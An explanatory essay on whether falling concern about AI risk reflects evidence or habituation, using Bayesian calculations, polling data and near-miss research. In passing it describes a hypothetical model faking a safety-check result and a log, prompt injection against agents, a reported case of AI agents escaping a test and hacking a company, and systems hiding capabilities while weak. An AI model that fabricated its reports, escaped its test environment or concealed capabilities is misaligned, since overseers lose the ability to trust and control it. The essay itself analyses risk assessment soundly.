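# How to Tell Whether Falling Concern About AI Risk Reflects Evidence or Habituation

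## What is the difference between learning that a risk is smaller and getting used to it?

Concern about AI risk is how seriously a person or organisation takes the possibility that artificial intelligence will cause large-scale harm, including human extinction. It can fall because people learn from better evidence that the danger is smaller than they had thought, or because they hear so much bad news that more of it stops affecting them. It is hard to tell from somebody's calm alone which of these happened, so an observer has to find out before deciding how much weight to give it.

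A hypothetical engineer at an AI company tests language models before release. One day a model reports the results of a safety check that it never ran, and when she questions it, it generates a fake log file to match. She stops work, writes to her manager and sleeps badly. Over the following year she records forty-nine more incidents of the same sort, none of which does any damage. When the fiftieth incident occurs, she just adds a line to a spreadsheet and carries on with her day.

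If she is getting used to it, and each repetition takes 5% off the strength of her reaction, then by the fiftieth incident the reaction is at about 8% of its original strength. If she is learning instead, she might give a 10% probability, after the first incident, to the claim that deception of this kind will lead to serious damage. Each later incident that ends harmlessly then takes 5% off the odds of that claim (the probability for it divided by the probability against). After forty-nine of those, her probability is roughly 0.9%, which is 9% of where it started. On one chart, the two curves would almost overlap, so you can't tell from the shape of the decline which process produced it. Whether a harmless ending justifies a 5% cut is a separate question.

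A third possible explanation for her shrug is that the first incident convinced her that these models deceive people, so she learned nothing new from the fiftieth. In that case, she reacts less to each incident but still thinks the danger is high. So before asking why concern fell, it helps to check whether people's estimate of the danger fell or only their reaction to each new incident.

### Three measures of concern

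One measure of concern is credence, the probability a person gives to a claim such as "AI will cause a catastrophe by 2040". Another is felt alarm, such as losing sleep over the risk. The third is committed resources, meaning the money, staff and time that someone is prepared to put into the problem and the delay they are prepared to accept. Organisations don't have feelings, so only their stated estimates and commitments can be measured.

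People can become less alarmed about a risk without changing their estimate of it or taking fewer precautions. A surgeon who no longer feels nervous before an operation still counts the sponges afterwards, and nobody would call her complacent. Fading alarm may even help someone who has to work on a frightening subject for years. It becomes a problem when feeling less alarmed is itself what leads people to lower their estimate of the risk or spend less on reducing it.

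People also express the same worry in different ways. Reuters (2026), in *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high*, mentioned two employees of the AI company Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, a scientist there, put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next decade above 10%, which is a credence. The other, a researcher, had left his job over such fears that month, which is a commitment of resources. We can't tell from this which of them thought the danger was greater.

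Polls also mix these measures, and the answers depend heavily on which one a question captures. In September 2026, 73% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll, in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In October, only 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction, according to the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Both results can hold at once, since a person can reasonably be concerned about a 5% chance of dying. The gap between them doesn't show that concern fell, because the two polls asked different questions. Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026) reports on a question closer to felt alarm, with 61% agreeing in July that the rise of AI made them anxious.

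### Updating, habituation and normalization of deviance

Calibrated updating means changing a credence by as much as the evidence warrants. In the long run, about one in ten of the claims to which a calibrated person gives 10% turn out to be true. An observer therefore can't tell from a single change of mind whether it was calibrated, and needs either a run of estimates with known outcomes or the evidence that prompted the change.

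Habituation is the weakening of a response caused by repetition of the stimulus rather than by news about the danger. Psychologists study it in the laboratory as a simple form of learning, in which the subject learns to stop responding. The definition concerns only the cause of the change, so a habituated person can still end up right. If the engineer overreacted to the first incident, a year of habituation might leave her with a sensible view. But she would have reached it by luck, because the same process would have calmed her even if the danger had been growing.

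The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "normalization of deviance" for what happens when a group comes to accept departures from its own standard because none has yet ended in disaster. The best-known case is the Space Shuttle Challenger. Normalization of deviance requires a shared standard and people with the authority to waive it. Suppose the engineer's team had a rule that any deceptive act by a model would halt its release. The team waives the rule once, for a model with an urgent deadline, and nothing bad happens. A few releases later, the team waives it as standard procedure.

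Habituation happens within one person and ends when that person leaves, but a lowered standard can outlast everyone who lowered it. A new hire who is shocked by the fiftieth incident hasn't habituated, but she signs the form anyway after her colleagues tell her how things work there. Luu's *Normalization of deviance*, a piece about software firms, describes how practices that everyone at a workplace considers ordinary visibly horrify outsiders. One of his examples is a company that lost perhaps half of its new hires within a year, though it was in most respects the nicest he had worked for.

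In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He uses the phrase for the "gradual and systemic over-reliance on LLM outputs, especially in agentic systems". LLMs are large language models, and agentic systems take actions as well as producing text. He says these models don't reliably follow instructions, especially when an attacker has planted hostile instructions in the material they read, which is called prompt injection. Engineers should therefore put access checks and other controls between a model's output and anything it can affect. He argues that in practice teams take a "temporary" shortcut, the system keeps working, and the shortcut becomes the new baseline. Companies drop human review because "it worked last time", and eventually forget why they had it.

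A system's success last time is some evidence that it is reliable, so the reasoning Rehberger attacks has some merit. But last time there was probably no attacker. A thousand smooth runs on ordinary inputs help show how the system handles such inputs, but they provide very little evidence about how it behaves under attack, which is what the controls were for.

Other practitioners recognised the description. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a note on the essay, connected it to his own worry about whether anybody would care about prompt injection without a headline-grabbing case of economic harm. Shostack (2026), in *Secure By Design roundup*, thought that people were coming to accept defences around AI that would be shocking in any other context. This is informed testimony from people who look at such systems for a living, but it isn't a measurement. Rehberger makes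 drift plausible with examples of vendors who ship agents while warning customers that those agents might compromise their machines, but he doesn't track one organisation's standards over time. His subject is also narrower than catastrophe, and a firm could get careless about prompt injection while its staff grew more worried about extinction.

### Signatures and the likelihood ratio

A falling curve fits both explanations, so an observer who wants to tell them apart needs a signature, which is an observation that is more probable if the decline is calibrated than if it is habituation, or the reverse. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the observation favors one explanation over the other. It is the probability of the observation under one explanation divided by its probability under the other.

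Suppose someone asks the engineer to name a finding from the past year that lowered her estimate of the danger, and she can't think of one. Say that people who have habituated fail this question with probability 0.6. People who updated on evidence sometimes fail it as well, because they forget, or because the evidence arrived in pieces too small to remember; say 0.2. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, and Bayes' rule gives the rest:

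new odds of habituation = old odds × likelihood ratio

The answer triples the odds of habituation for any observer. An observer who began at even odds is now at 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. One who began at 1 to 4, or 20%, is now at 3 to 4, or about 43%, and still thinks habituation is less likely than not.

The test must also be able to count against habituation. If the engineer does name a finding, and the probability of that is 0.4 under habituation and 0.8 under updating, the ratio is one half, and even odds on habituation fall to 1 to 2. These figures are made up for illustration, and real ones would mostly be rough judgements. The curve by itself has a ratio of about 1, so it barely changes the odds.

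A decline can also come from both. If the engineer's alarm dropped from 8 to 3 on a ten-point scale, but a careful review of the evidence would have justified a drop only to 6, then two of the five points reflect learning. The other three have some other cause, quite possibly habituation, though boredom with the topic, a new employer or calmer friends might account for some of them. So the two hypotheses are best read as claims about which process caused most of the decline, and a high likelihood ratio in favour of habituation doesn't show that she learned nothing.

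### Which way concern is moving

Among the general public, concern about AI isn't falling overall, and by several measures it rose during 2026. The longest consistent series comes from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). It gives the percentage of US adults whom the growing use of AI in daily life makes more concerned than excited:

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
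|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

The 2026 survey has a margin of error of 1.8 points, and the 2021 question was worded slightly differently (Pew Research Center, 2026, topline). Neither affects the main pattern, a jump between 2022 and 2023 followed by a plateau.

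Within the plateau, concern moved in opposite directions in different age groups. After 2023, the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% to 55%, while the share among those aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% to 47%. The margin of error is wider for a single age group than for the whole sample, but a 12-point drop over three consecutive falls is hard to put down to chance. The engineer's problem applies to this decline. Most of the people who left the "more concerned" group must have moved to "equally concerned and excited", since the share more excited than concerned only rose from 7% to 8%. About a fifth of the age band also turned over in three years as people aged in and out of it, so some of the change may not involve anyone changing their mind. And the question is about daily life, so it doesn't show what these people think about catastrophe.

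There is a similar pattern by party over a shorter period. In Pew's June 2025 survey, which prorevnews (2026) reposted, concern was almost equal among Republicans (50%) and Democrats (51%). Republican concern had fallen 9 points since 2023, while Democratic concern had risen.

Other polls from 2026 mostly show concern rising slightly. Lange and Rozen (2026), in *Half of Americans fear AI*, reported that 73% of Americans were worried about increased use of AI, up from 68% in 2023. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% a month earlier. Reuters noted that this was the highest share since the question was first asked in March, but a three-point rise in a poll with a three-point margin of error is weak evidence on its own. Gallup (2026) found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%, ending two years of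 slow improvement but remaining above its 2023 and 2024 levels. Quinnipiac University Poll found little change between March and September in whether people expected AI to do more harm than good in their own lives. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in Britain too.

Some of the most recent surveys report only the level of concern. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans held that opinion in late September. *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (Komsomolskaya Pravda, 2026) covers a Russian survey from early November, in which 59% called fears of losing control of AI definitely or probably justified.

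Concern about extinction in particular may have fallen. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% chose one of the top two levels of concern. By November, that figure was 43% (YouGov, 2023). A survey from the end of 2024, reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, asked a very similar question and found that 36% were very or somewhat concerned. If these surveys are comparable, which is uncertain, concern fell by roughly a fifth in twenty months. Models became much more capable over that period, so it is reasonable to ask whether people were getting used to the risk.

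Comparing people who use AI a lot with people who don't doesn't reliably reveal habituation. In 2023, YouGov found that 63% of frequent users were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used it. Stoxos' *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* (2026) covers Chapman University's April 2026 survey of American fears, in which users were the less worried group. In that survey, 46% of weekly users feared that AI would harm the political process, compared with 55% of people who never used it. This reversal doesn't show that users got used to the risk in between, because the first question was about extinction and the second was about politics. People who dislike AI also presumably avoid it, which would produce the 2026 pattern without habituation.

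The evidence on specialists is thinner and consists largely of individual statements. The Next Web (2026) reported that 73% of AI experts expected a good effect on how people do their jobs, against 23% of the public, but that compares the two groups' views about work and doesn't show whether concern about risk has changed. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), two of the best-known sceptics of AI catastrophe, provide a more telling case in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the company Hugging Face, the two wrote that they had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, and that they had underestimated how fast capabilities could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. They also listed what they still believed, including that dangerous behaviour would become visible while agents were far from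 able to do serious harm. We would expect people responding to evidence to name the claim that failed and the event that refuted it, as they did. This doesn't prove that the evidence changed their views, since the public reaction to the incidents was fierce and sceptics feel pressure too.

The question of learning versus habituation applies to Americans in their fifties, Republicans between 2023 and 2025, and perhaps the public in 2024, but not to society as a whole in 2026. It also applies to any engineer, laboratory or regulator whose reaction to one kind of incident has faded while general concern grew.

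Concern can also rise for reasons unrelated to the size of the risk. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) recorded a sudden jump, after six years of tracking, in the share of people who saw AI as a top threat to human survival. Newspapers carried many warnings of extinction that year, but better chatbots also arrived in the same months, so we can't tell how much of the jump came from publicity and how much from new evidence. Fear may also spill over from other events. Coverage of the Chapman survey in Stoxos suggests that worries about biological warfare and terrorism might reflect a wider unease during a conflict with Iran.

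Politics is probably the clearest case. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in September 2026. President Trump has called the warnings a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH. The models are equally dangerous to members of both parties. If two groups that were equally worried drift that far apart, something other than the danger is changing the views of at least one of them. It could be the news they see or the people they want to agree with, and the polls don't show which. We should ask a newly worried Democrat, like the engineer, what they learned that changed their mind.

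## How much should concern fall when incidents keep ending without catastrophe?

None of the incidents in the engineer's year did any damage, and that should lower her estimate of the danger a little. A catastrophe would have raised her estimate to near certainty, so the absence of one has to lower it. This follows from conservation of expected evidence, the theorem that the average of one's possible future credences, weighted by their probability, equals one's present credence. How far her estimate should fall depends on how probable a year without damage was even if the danger was real.

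### The arithmetic of quiet years

Suppose an observer assigns a 50% probability to each of two hypotheses about AI. Under the high-risk hypothesis, the chance of catastrophe is 5% a year. Under the low-risk hypothesis, it is 0.1% a year. Three years then pass without a catastrophe.

probability of three quiet years if the risk is high = 0.95³ ≈ 0.857

probability of three quiet years if the risk is low = 0.999³ ≈ 0.997

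likelihood ratio = 0.857 / 0.997 ≈ 0.86

Her even odds become 0.86 to 1, so her credence in the high-risk hypothesis falls from 50% to about 46%. The fall is small because, even under the high-risk hypothesis, three years without a catastrophe had a probability of 86%. Her overall chance of a catastrophe in the following year, averaged over both hypotheses, falls from 2.55% to about 2.37%. At this rate, it would take about 44 years without a catastrophe for her credence in the high-risk hypothesis to fall from 50% to 10%.

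Scott Alexander does a similar calculation in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He compares the theory that each new type of weapon the US gives Ukraine carries a 2% chance that Putin launches a tactical nuclear weapon with the theory that the chance is zero. If both theories start at 50%, three deliveries without a nuclear launch only lower the first to 48.5%.

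Survival is much stronger evidence against confident predictions of disaster. In another of Alexander's examples, a pundit gives a 90% chance that a party will set up a dictatorship in its next term, you think the chance is practically zero, and you trust her judgement as much as your own. Your estimate should start at about 45% and fall to 0.09% after three elections without a dictatorship. So anyone who thought catastrophe was nearly certain each year from 2023 should have dropped that view by now, but could still reasonably put the risk at a few per cent a year.

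A real engineering case falls between these extremes. *Quantitative system risk assessment from incomplete data with belief networks* (2019) estimates the chance that a cargo spacecraft explodes as it re-enters the atmosphere. The prior, built from expert judgement, put that chance at about 17%. All five spacecraft re-entered without an explosion, and the estimate fell to 10%. That is a drop of about two fifths, but from a high starting point. The risk also remained uncertain after five successes, with a 95% interval from 2% to 25%.

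Physicists ran into the same limit when they tried to rule out a disaster at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator whose collisions some feared might create strangelets, a hypothetical form of matter that could destroy the Earth. One safety argument was that cosmic rays have caused comparable collisions on the Moon throughout its history without destroying it. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* objects that this excludes only a high probability of disaster. On the most conservative calculation, the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving even if the chance of catastrophe at the collider were one in 10,000, which is still a serious risk when the Earth is at stake.

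The engineer took 5% off the odds of serious damage after every harmless incident. That is right if she expects about one incident in twenty to do serious damage if the danger is real. If she expects one in a thousand, forty-nine harmless incidents should have lowered her estimate from 10% to only about 9.6%, not to the 0.9% she reached. She can't know how large the cut should be until she estimates how often incidents would do serious damage if the danger were real.

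When nobody can agree on a starting estimate, safety engineers sometimes use the least favourable one. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) describes this method, conservative Bayesian inference, for robots that enter an unsafe state and might fail catastrophically from it. An expert only has to state, for example, 90% confidence that the chance of catastrophe from that state is below 0.001. The method then finds the starting beliefs that fit this statement and give the highest risk after the failure-free runs. In this example, the worst-case risk per run is about 10% before any evidence, 1.2% after three failure-free runs and 0.2% after fifty. The estimate falls most over the first few runs, because they rule out very high failure rates, and more slowly after that.

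### What a near miss adds

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Suppose that in the third year an AI system gets out of a test environment, reaches a hospital's network and happens to stop there. The observer judges that such an event, in a period without catastrophe, is four times as probable if the risk is high. Her odds rise from 0.86 to 0.86 × 4 = 3.44, several times more than three years without catastrophe had lowered them, and her credence in high risk rises from 46% to about 77%.

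The answer depends heavily on that factor of four:

| Likelihood ratio of the near miss (high risk to low risk) | Credence in high risk afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 4 | 77% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 1 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 30% |

*The fair reward problem* (2019) describes how nuclear engineers measure how close a plant came to disaster. They use detailed models of each plant to calculate the chance that a fault would have gone on to damage the core. Serious nuclear accidents are few, but there are hundreds of these partial accident sequences, and they contain more information than a count of disasters. A similar calculation for AI would need failure rates for each safeguard between a misbehaving model and serious harm, and most of those rates would be guesses for now.

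It helps to split the ratio in two. A near miss means that a hazard appeared and that it did no harm, and each part can favour either hypothesis:

ratio of the near miss = ratio for the hazard appearing × ratio for it doing no harm

Hurricanes hit flimsy and sturdy houses equally often, so when one hits a house without damaging it, the first ratio is 1. If a flimsy house survives such a storm 60% of the time and a sturdy one 95%, the second ratio is 0.63, and the owner should become more confident in the house. If the hurricane instead weakens offshore by luck, both ratios are close to 1, because the house never faced strong wind. When a model tries to break out of a test and fails, concern may need to rise. If models with dangerous tendencies try this ten times as often as harmless ones, and the barrier holds equally well against both, the first ratio is 10 and the second is 1, so the attempt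 is evidence that the model is dangerous even though it failed.

The ratio falls below one when the hazard was expected anyway and the event showed that a defence works. It can also fall below one because of how people report incidents. *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (BYU News, 2014) describes Peter Madsen's study of anomalies from two decades of unmanned NASA flights, and says that near misses were less likely to be reported when the agency's safety climate was poor. If near misses happen twice as often at careless AI companies, but careful ones are four times as likely to report them, then a reported near miss has a ratio of one half and is mild evidence of care. By the same reasoning, the absence of reported near misses at a company is little reason to be less concerned about it.

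### How people actually read near misses

In *Close encounters*, the decision researcher Robin Dillon says people can see the same event as a resilient near miss, in which the system withstood the danger, or as a vulnerable near miss, in which disaster almost happened. Both readings are possible because the event contains a threat and an escape, and people can focus on either. In the near misses Dillon discusses, chance prevented the harm, so the escape alone is little reason to feel safer.

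People tend to feel safer after a near miss, whether or not the risk has fallen. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions ended in success, a near miss or failure. They rated the manager with the near miss about as well as the successful one, but their ratings of the manager who failed were significantly different. In a later experiment, students ran the daily operations of a simulated mission for payoffs and could consult estimates of possible wheel damage. All of them received the same failure data, but only one group received an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. Across the set of studies that included this experiment, people with near-miss information chose the riskier option more often.

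The researchers considered whether participants were just updating on the evidence. Their analysis suggested that participants felt the risk was lower without necessarily reducing their estimate of the probability of failure. In the terms of the previous section, felt alarm and willingness to take precautions fell together, while credence may have stayed the same. Checking only the stated probabilities could therefore have missed the change.

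Later experiments covered natural disasters. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) examined decisions about flood insurance and about evacuating before a hurricane. A release on Newswise reports that people who had experienced a near miss chose less insurance than people who had not, sometimes none, and were less willing to evacuate. This was true of risk experts as well as the general public. That finding seems at odds with an article published by AIHA, an association of workplace health professionals, which claims that safety professionals are nearly alone in routinely treating near misses as warnings before anything bad happens. Perhaps professionals treat near misses this way at work but forget to when they choose insurance.

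Near misses can prompt action as well as complacency. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used scenarios involving a hurricane, a cruise, and an oil rig in the path of a storm. Near misses encouraged complacency when they were seen as disasters that did not occur, and action when they were seen as disasters that almost happened. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, told people about a past near miss without damage, about a past near miss with obvious harm, or nothing about past storms. Only the harmless near miss reduced protective action, partly because it made people more optimistic in general, though it did not change their appetite for risk.

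Personality also affects how people react to near misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-item scale, developed with 298 online respondents, that measures how far a person tends to see near misses as signs of vulnerability or resilience. Scores on the scale predicted how people responded to a disaster scenario. Two engineers could therefore read the same incident log and be alarmed to different degrees, even if neither has habituated.

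Most of this evidence comes from hypothetical choices. For *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2024) interviewed 871 Florida residents by telephone while a real hurricane approached, and surveyed 255 of them again some months after it had missed the state. Worry about flooding had fallen, but it would have fallen in well-calibrated people too, because the storm had gone, and the survey had no comparison group of people who hadn't faced the threat. Another field result points the other way. A 1998 study by Dow and Cutter, cited by Dillon, looked at two hurricanes in 1996 and found that evacuating unnecessarily for the first played only a minor role in how South Carolinians responded to the second.

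These studies make it plausible that harmless AI incidents reduce people's caution more than they should, but none of them tested AI incidents or followed people through fifty near misses.

### When the risk changes as systems improve

The calculation for three quiet years used a constant yearly risk. That is reasonable for one type of spacecraft, but AI companies keep replacing their systems with more capable ones. If systems become dangerous only above some level of capability, years of safety with weaker systems may be very little evidence that the next one is safe.

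Alexander makes this case with the example of a doctor who warns a patient that 100 mg of an experimental drug might not be safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor repeats the warning at 250 mg and 500 mg, and the patient is fine both times. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander thinks that critics of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, made the patient's mistake when they argued that people had already worried about models trained with 10²³ and then 10²⁴ computing operations, and had been wrong both times.

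When AI capability increases without catastrophe, that is some evidence of safety, and a simple model shows how much. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI becomes catastrophic somewhere in the next ten steps of capability, with each step equally likely to be the dangerous one. The first step then has a 5% chance of disaster. After three harmless steps, the chance that any of the ten is dangerous has fallen from 50% to 41%. But the chance that the next step is the dangerous one has risen from 5% to 5.9%, because three of the steps that could have been dangerous have been ruled out. An observer could therefore be right to worry less about AI overall and more about the next release.

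Several facts about AI suggest that danger has a threshold. A system that can't quite get through a company's security fails every time, and a slightly better one may get through on its first attempt. A system with harmful aims might also behave well while it is too weak to succeed, in which case good behaviour would be about as likely from a dangerous system as from a safe one. The drug analogy is weakest in its claim that danger must arrive eventually. Every drug is toxic at some dose, and a patient's body doesn't get stronger as the dose goes up, but defences against AI might improve along with the systems.

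The argument that AI would fail gradually draws on other complex systems, such as nuclear power, where many partial failures occur for each disaster. Large numbers of people use AI systems for many tasks, so a dangerous tendency has many chances to appear, and early attempts at something difficult are usually clumsy. Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that dangerous behaviour would become visible well before agents could do serious harm, a forecast they have since reviewed. Suppose they are right, and the chance of seeing no serious lesser harms in three years is 20% if a catastrophe is coming and 90% if it isn't. Three years without such harms should then lower an observer's estimate of the probability of catastrophe from 50% to about 18%, a far bigger fall than the absence of catastrophe alone could justify.

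Concern should fall for this reason only when the smaller harms are really absent. Anyone who would have been reassured by a clean record must count the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as substantial bad news, unless they can show that they would expect such a failure even from systems on a safe path. People who believe in a threshold should change their minds less in response to either a clean record or minor incidents. The gradual view seems more convincing for accidents caused by careless or overeager agents, and the threshold view for systems that could deliberately hide their capabilities.

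Since nobody knows which view is right, an observer shouldn't rely on either calculation alone. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) points out that a calculated risk is only the risk if the argument behind it is sound, and gives a way to allow for error:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is unsound) × P(unsound)

After three quiet years, the constant-risk model gave a 2.37% risk for the next year. If there is a 30% chance that the model is wrong because systems are about to cross a threshold that would raise the risk to 10%, the overall risk is about 4.7%, almost double the model's estimate and higher than the 2.55% the observer started with.

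### When the fall is too large

A decline much larger than any defensible likelihood ratio justifies is a sign of habituation. Suppose someone's credence in the high-risk hypothesis fell from 50% to 10% over three years, and they explain this by saying that nothing happened. If the risk was constant, three years without catastrophe justify that fall only if "high risk" meant about a 52% chance of catastrophe every year. Even a 20% yearly chance would lower their credence only to 34%. A 5% yearly chance would lower it to about 46%, so something else would have to explain about 36 of the 40 points.

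Worried people can fail the same test. Someone who raises their probability that risk is high from 46% to 95% after a single near miss has treated that near miss as about 22 times as likely if risk is high as if it is low. They should be able to explain why they used a factor of 22 rather than two or three.

This signature can mislead because people may have good evidence that they haven't listed. To get from 46% to 10%, a person needs further evidence that is about eight times as likely if the risk is low than if it is high. Three independent findings, each twice as likely if the risk is low, would be enough, and someone who works with these systems every day could easily have picked up three without being able to list them. An observer should therefore ask about other evidence before treating the gap as habituation. It is preferable to ask before showing the person the calculation, because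 knowing about the 36-point gap gives them a reason to search for evidence that would explain it.

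## Would the opposite evidence have raised concern?

To judge whether someone's concern has fallen too far, an observer has to estimate how likely a quiet year would be if the danger were real, and people disagree about that. Another check involves only asking the person how they would have reacted to the opposite news. If a piece of news lowered their concern, the opposite news should have raised it. Someone who would have felt reassured either way didn't get that reassurance from the news.

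The check relies on conservation of expected evidence, which has a two-line proof. Let H be a claim, such as "this model has a dangerous flaw", and let E be a possible event, such as a serious incident this quarter.

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The first line holds because E either happens or doesn't. The second uses the definition of conditional probability, where P(H | E) means the probability of H given E. For anyone who updates by Bayes' rule, P(H | E) is the credence they will have in H after seeing E. So the right-hand side is the average of their possible future credences, and it equals their credence now. An average lies between the numbers being averaged, so if E would lower the credence, the absence of E must raise it.

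Yudkowsky gives this proof in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* and concludes that nobody can plan an investigation that will, on average, confirm what they already believe. Suppose a company commissions a safety evaluation to reassure its staff. If the staff can expect the results to lower their concern on average, they should already be less concerned.

The proof assumes that people can tell which observation they have made. Some philosophers, known as externalists, deny that we always know what our evidence is. *Updating for Externalists* discusses Salow's result that an externalist who follows the standard updating rule could design experiments guaranteed to raise their credence in a claim, whether or not it is true. The paper concludes that externalists need a different rule. A more ordinary version of the problem arises when a team decides only afterwards whether an event counted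 as an incident, because it can then classify each quarter's events in a way that reassures it.

### Witches and saboteurs

Yudkowsky takes his first example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. The courts treated a bad life as proof of guilt, and a good life as proof too, because witches supposedly try to seem virtuous. Fear in prison counted against the accused, and so did calm. Anyone who followed a single trial would have seen the court draw a conclusion from a fact, but Spee dealt with enough of the accused to see that the opposite fact led to the same conclusion.

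Suppose a court thought a woman 30% likely to be guilty, and would have raised that to 50% whether it heard that her life was good or bad. Then it should have thought her 50% likely to be guilty before it heard anything about her life. The inquiry into her character gave the court no evidence about her guilt, although the court would have cited it as a reason.

The second example comes from the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War. Eleven weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, California's attorney general, Earl Warren, testified at a congressional hearing. There had been no sabotage in the state, which Warren (1942), in *California Attorney General Earl Warren*, called "the most ominous sign in our whole situation" because he believed saboteurs were waiting for a chosen date. In *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, Yudkowsky accepts that a secret organisation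 might wait, but points out that a period with no sabotage is more likely if no such organisation exists. The lack of sabotage should therefore have made Warren less confident that there was one.

Some readers of that essay defended Warren, arguing that he was comparing three hypotheses rather than two. Some made-up numbers show how far this defence can go:

| Hypothesis | Credence before | Chance of no sabotage so far | Credence after |
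|---|---|---|---|
| No saboteurs | 40% | 100% | 57% |
| Disorganised saboteurs | 40% | 30% | 17% |
| A disciplined group, waiting | 20% | 90% | 26% |

The absence of sabotage does make a disciplined group more probable, because it is strong evidence against disorganised saboteurs. But it lowers the probability that there are any saboteurs from 60% to 43%. The probability of a disciplined group would have risen a lot only if Warren had been nearly certain of a threat beforehand. If he had put 2% on no saboteurs, 58% on disorganised ones and 40% on a disciplined group, the absence of sabotage would have raised that 40% to 65%.

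His grounds for such certainty were weak. In *Testimony of Hon. Earl Warren, Attorney General of the State of California*, Warren relied partly on maps that showed Japanese people living near airfields, railways and power lines. The maps covered only land that Japanese people owned, occupied or controlled, so they couldn't show whether other farmers lived just as close. For comparison, he did point to a fertile valley with no strategic sites and no Japanese residents, and to a coastal plain where, he said, Japanese people lived only beside strategic sites and not on the equally good land in between. But he also conceded that many people lived where they did by coincidence. Masaoka's *Some Recollections of, and Reflections on, 1942* quotes a longer extract in which Warren added that nobody knew when the disaster would come, which meant he could explain away any number of quiet months.

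### When an incident lowers concern

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous flaw. She puts the chance of a serious incident this quarter at 30% if the flaw exists and 5% if it doesn't.

probability of an incident = 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10

credence after an incident = (0.2 × 0.3) / 0.10 = 60%

credence after a quiet quarter = (0.2 × 0.7) / 0.90 ≈ 15.6%

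average = 0.10 × 60% + 0.90 × 15.6% ≈ 20%

Her colleague also starts at 20% and would also go to 15.6% after a quiet quarter. But after an incident, he would say "we caught it, so the safeguards work" and go to 18%. His average future credence is 0.10 × 18% + 0.90 × 15.6%, or about 15.8%. If he would respond this way, he shouldn't be at 20% now. Changing his estimate of how often incidents happen wouldn't fix this, because any average of 18% and 15.6% is below 20%.

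After a quiet quarter, nobody could tell these two people apart, because they hold the same credence and would give the same reason for it. The difference would appear only after an incident, or if someone asked them what they would have thought after one.

Over time, it becomes very large. Suppose there is a serious incident every quarter, and each one shifts the colleague's odds by the same factor as the first. After eight incidents, his credence in the flaw would fall to about 8%. The engineer treats each incident as six times as probable if the flaw exists as if it doesn't. She would reach 90% after only two incidents, provided they are independent of one another given the flaw or its absence.

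### Concern can fall nine times in ten

You can predict which way your beliefs will probably move without violating the theorem, although people often remember it as ruling this out. The engineer can expect her concern to fall in nine quarters out of ten without being inconsistent. A quiet quarter lowers her credence by 4.4 points, and an incident raises it by 40. Multiplied by their probabilities, the fall and the rise both come to 4 points, so her expected change is zero.

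Demski's *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains the error as confusing the direction of a change with its size. His example is someone who believes a universal law. They expect most observations to fit the law, and each one that does makes them slightly more confident, but a single counterexample would destroy the belief. They can therefore predict the direction of their next update about as confidently as they believe the law.

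The same pattern is common in forecasting. In *Rational predictions often update predictably*, Lewis (2023) discusses questions such as whether a head of state will die before a given date. Each day leaves less time for it to happen, so good forecasters keep lowering their estimates a little. If they went straight to zero to get ahead of the trend, they would be overconfident.

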